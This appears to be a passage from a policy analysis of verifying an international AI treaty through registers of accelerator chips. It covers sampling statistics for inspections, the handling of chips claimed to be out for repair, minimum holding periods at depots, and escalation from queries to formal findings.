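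Nuclear operators already combine the two approaches. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires both inventory change reports and status reports based on a physical inventory. According to FindLaw's copy of the US rules, whoever transfers nuclear material must file a change report by the end of the next working day, and the recipient must file one within 10 days. Ten days would be too long for accelerators, because if every delivery to the example site took that long to confirm, about 660 accelerators would be in its racks while the register still listed them with the sender.

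Scher and Thiergart think a registry of chip owners and locations, updated at each sale, could be ready in under a year. But updating it only at sales would miss most repairs. The best schedule for the example site is probably a report within a day for each accelerator that leaves or enters, a weekly batch for moves inside the building, and a full balance every quarter.

### How many accelerators to check

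A full count of 105,000 accelerators would take one inspector 250 working days, at one minute per accelerator and seven hours a day. By comparison, Baker cites an IAEA estimate that verifying the stock of a large nuclear facility can take up to 10 inspectors one to two weeks. The operator could do the count instead, using software for the working accelerators, and inspectors could test the result with a random sample.

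Suppose a list has N accelerators and d of them are missing. Each random check has a chance of 1 − d/N of landing on one that is present. The chance that n checks find at least one missing accelerator is therefore:

1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, n is roughly 3 × N/d. The formula allows for inspectors picking the same accelerator twice, so it slightly overstates the number of checks they need. The next table uses N = 100,000 and Shavit's estimate that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year.

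| Missing accelerators | Checks for 95% confidence | Inspectors for four samples a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 1.2 |
| 300 | about 1,000 | 4 |
| 100 | about 3,000 | 12 |
| 16 | about 18,700 | 75 |

A small sample can thus rule out a large diversion, but not one near the draft treaty's threshold. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021, according to Shavit, and testing this one site to the strictest standard would take more than a quarter of that number. His estimate includes examining each chip's logs and looking for tampering, so reading only serial numbers would be faster.

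In *Part III*, a study of AI chips with built-in security processors, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also propose random visits to check that registered owners still have their devices. They apply the same formula to a different check, testing one in every 1,000 newly made devices for sabotage. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this testing would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

Inspectors can get more from the same number of checks by sampling risky groups separately. If 100 accelerators were missing and all of them came from the 5,000 spares, about 150 checks in the storeroom would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A sample spread over the whole site would need about 20 times as many checks for the same chance. An operator who knew that inspectors concentrated on the storeroom would take accelerators from the racks instead, so inspectors have to make some checks across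 the rest of the site too.

Attestation can narrow the search. The verifier could have every working H100 attest on the same day, then look more closely at those that don't respond and at models that can't attest. It would still need to check some chips in the racks, because an accelerator in another building can attest too.

The timing of visits matters as much as the number of checks. Inspectors who examined 100 accelerators every week would make about 500 checks in the 39 days that the 300 missing accelerators would need for a forbidden run, and would have a 78% chance of finding a gap before the run ended. A single sample of 1,300 at the end of the quarter would require the same number of checks over the quarter and be more likely to reveal a gap, but it might come weeks after the run had ended. Baker recommends short-notice visits at random times, which also make it harder to move hardware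 beforehand.

A sample drawn from the register can't reveal unlisted accelerators, so inspectors should also choose slots and shelves at random, read the numbers on the accelerators there and look them up in the register. The same formula applies, with d as the number of unlisted accelerators and N as the total number on site.

Several owners could each contribute a few accelerators to a hidden cluster, with too few missing from any one site for a sample to find. Shavit suggests treating all owners as one. Finding at least one of 1,000 missing accelerators among 20.2 million would take about 60,500 checks, so one worldwide sample a year would need roughly 60 inspectors. Finding at least one of 16 would take 3.8 million checks.

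### When the missing accelerator is "out for repair"

An operator who can't produce an accelerator can easily say it has gone for repair. At the example site this would often be true. With 600 units away for repair, a sample of 300 drawn from all the site's entries would include one or two of them on average.

The register should already show where an accelerator is before inspectors draw its number. If it listed the accelerator as "at repairer" the day before, the operator's explanation is at least consistent with the record. If the operator changes the status code after the draw, the inspector should treat the accelerator as missing. An operator who wants to use repair as an excuse therefore has to file false repair reports in advance, which would place the diverted accelerators in a group of only 600.

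**Checking at the repairer.** Sampling that group is very effective because it is so small. If 100 of the 600 repairs were false, 17 checks at repairers would find at least one with 95% confidence. If the same 100 were spread through the main list, it would take about 3,000 checks. If only 40 repairs were false, inspectors would still need only about 44 checks at repairers. Inspectors in the repairer's country would ask to see the module within, say, two days. They could compare the operator's reports with the vendor's records to help choose which modules to check.

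If a drawn number belongs to a module that is off site, inspectors should draw another so that they still see 300 accelerators on site. They must also keep the original number in the sample until someone has seen that module. Otherwise, an operator could avoid a check on any missing module by claiming it was out for repair.

Baker suggests a minimum holding period, which the verifier could use to stop a depot from claiming that it has already sent a module on. He compares this to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which a plant records movements of material as they happen, in a form it can't later change, so that inspectors can check them when they arrive unannounced.

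Suppose depots had to keep each module for at least seven days and inspectors visited once every 30 days, at a random time. A module would have about a 23% chance of being there during a visit. If an operator and a depot faked ten shipments, each in a different month, there would be about a 93% chance of a visit during at least one of the supposed stays. The rule would add little delay to repairs, which the example assumes take 45 days on average. It would be more of a burden for brokers, who make money by reselling hardware quickly. It would not help with modules leaving a data center after three years of use, since they have already been there far longer than the minimum. For those, the verifier would have to rely on random holds before shipment.

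The operating hours stored on Nvidia's boards may also help show whether a returned module was in use while it was supposedly being repaired. A module that spent 90 days at a repairer and came back with 2,000 more hours was running almost the whole time, far longer than a repair test should take. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that chips log when they are on and off, and that owners explain any powered-down periods to inspectors. An operator could avoid this check by never bringing the diverted accelerator back, but missing the repair deadline would then expose the diversion.

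### From a question to a finding

Most discrepancies should lead only to a question. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a query from another state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But the technical body's staff should handle routine register queries directly with operators, because 300 formal complaints between governments every quarter would soon discredit the process.

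The steps below are a proposal that uses the draft's deadlines and its threshold.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Any accelerator missing or unlisted | Question to the operator, with an answer due in five days |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents still unexplained, in one quarter or in total | Inspection of the site and its repairers |
| A listed accelerator at an undeclared site, a forged record, or refusal of access | Formal finding, after the operator has had a chance to reply |

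In the worked quarter, all 300 missing accelerators would prompt questions, and the 30 still unaccounted for afterwards would prompt an inspection. If inspectors found 25 of them in a mislabelled crate, the last five would stay on the open list without further action. If one of the 30 turned up in an undeclared cluster, it would be stronger evidence than the gap of 300. A treaty with a training limit of 10²⁷ operations could set the inspection trigger much higher.

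A gap's size alone shouldn't be enough for a finding, because honest operators will sometimes exceed any limit. The world's 20.2 million chips would fill about 200 sites the size of the example. If each site had a 1% chance per quarter of an innocent gap above the trigger, there would be about eight false alarms a year. That many extra inspections are manageable, but treating each alarm as a violation could wreck an agreement between rival states.

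Refusal to cooperate is different because the operator controls it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could presume, as nuclear inspectors do, that refusal indicates a real violation, or it could make refusal a procedural violation in itself. The second option suits a chip register better because the technical body could find an operator in violation for missing a deadline or locking a storeroom, without having to prove where the accelerators went.

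The draft treaty also allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials from another state could search vehicles leaving the site before then. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, so inspectors should save them for undeclared buildings and use their ordinary access to declared sites to settle register discrepancies.

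A challenge inspection or a finding would need approval from the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could block action against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body collects, including registers and inspection results. If China blocked a finding about 300 missing accelerators in one of its data centers, the United States would still have the serial numbers and could decide for itself whether to stay in the agreement.
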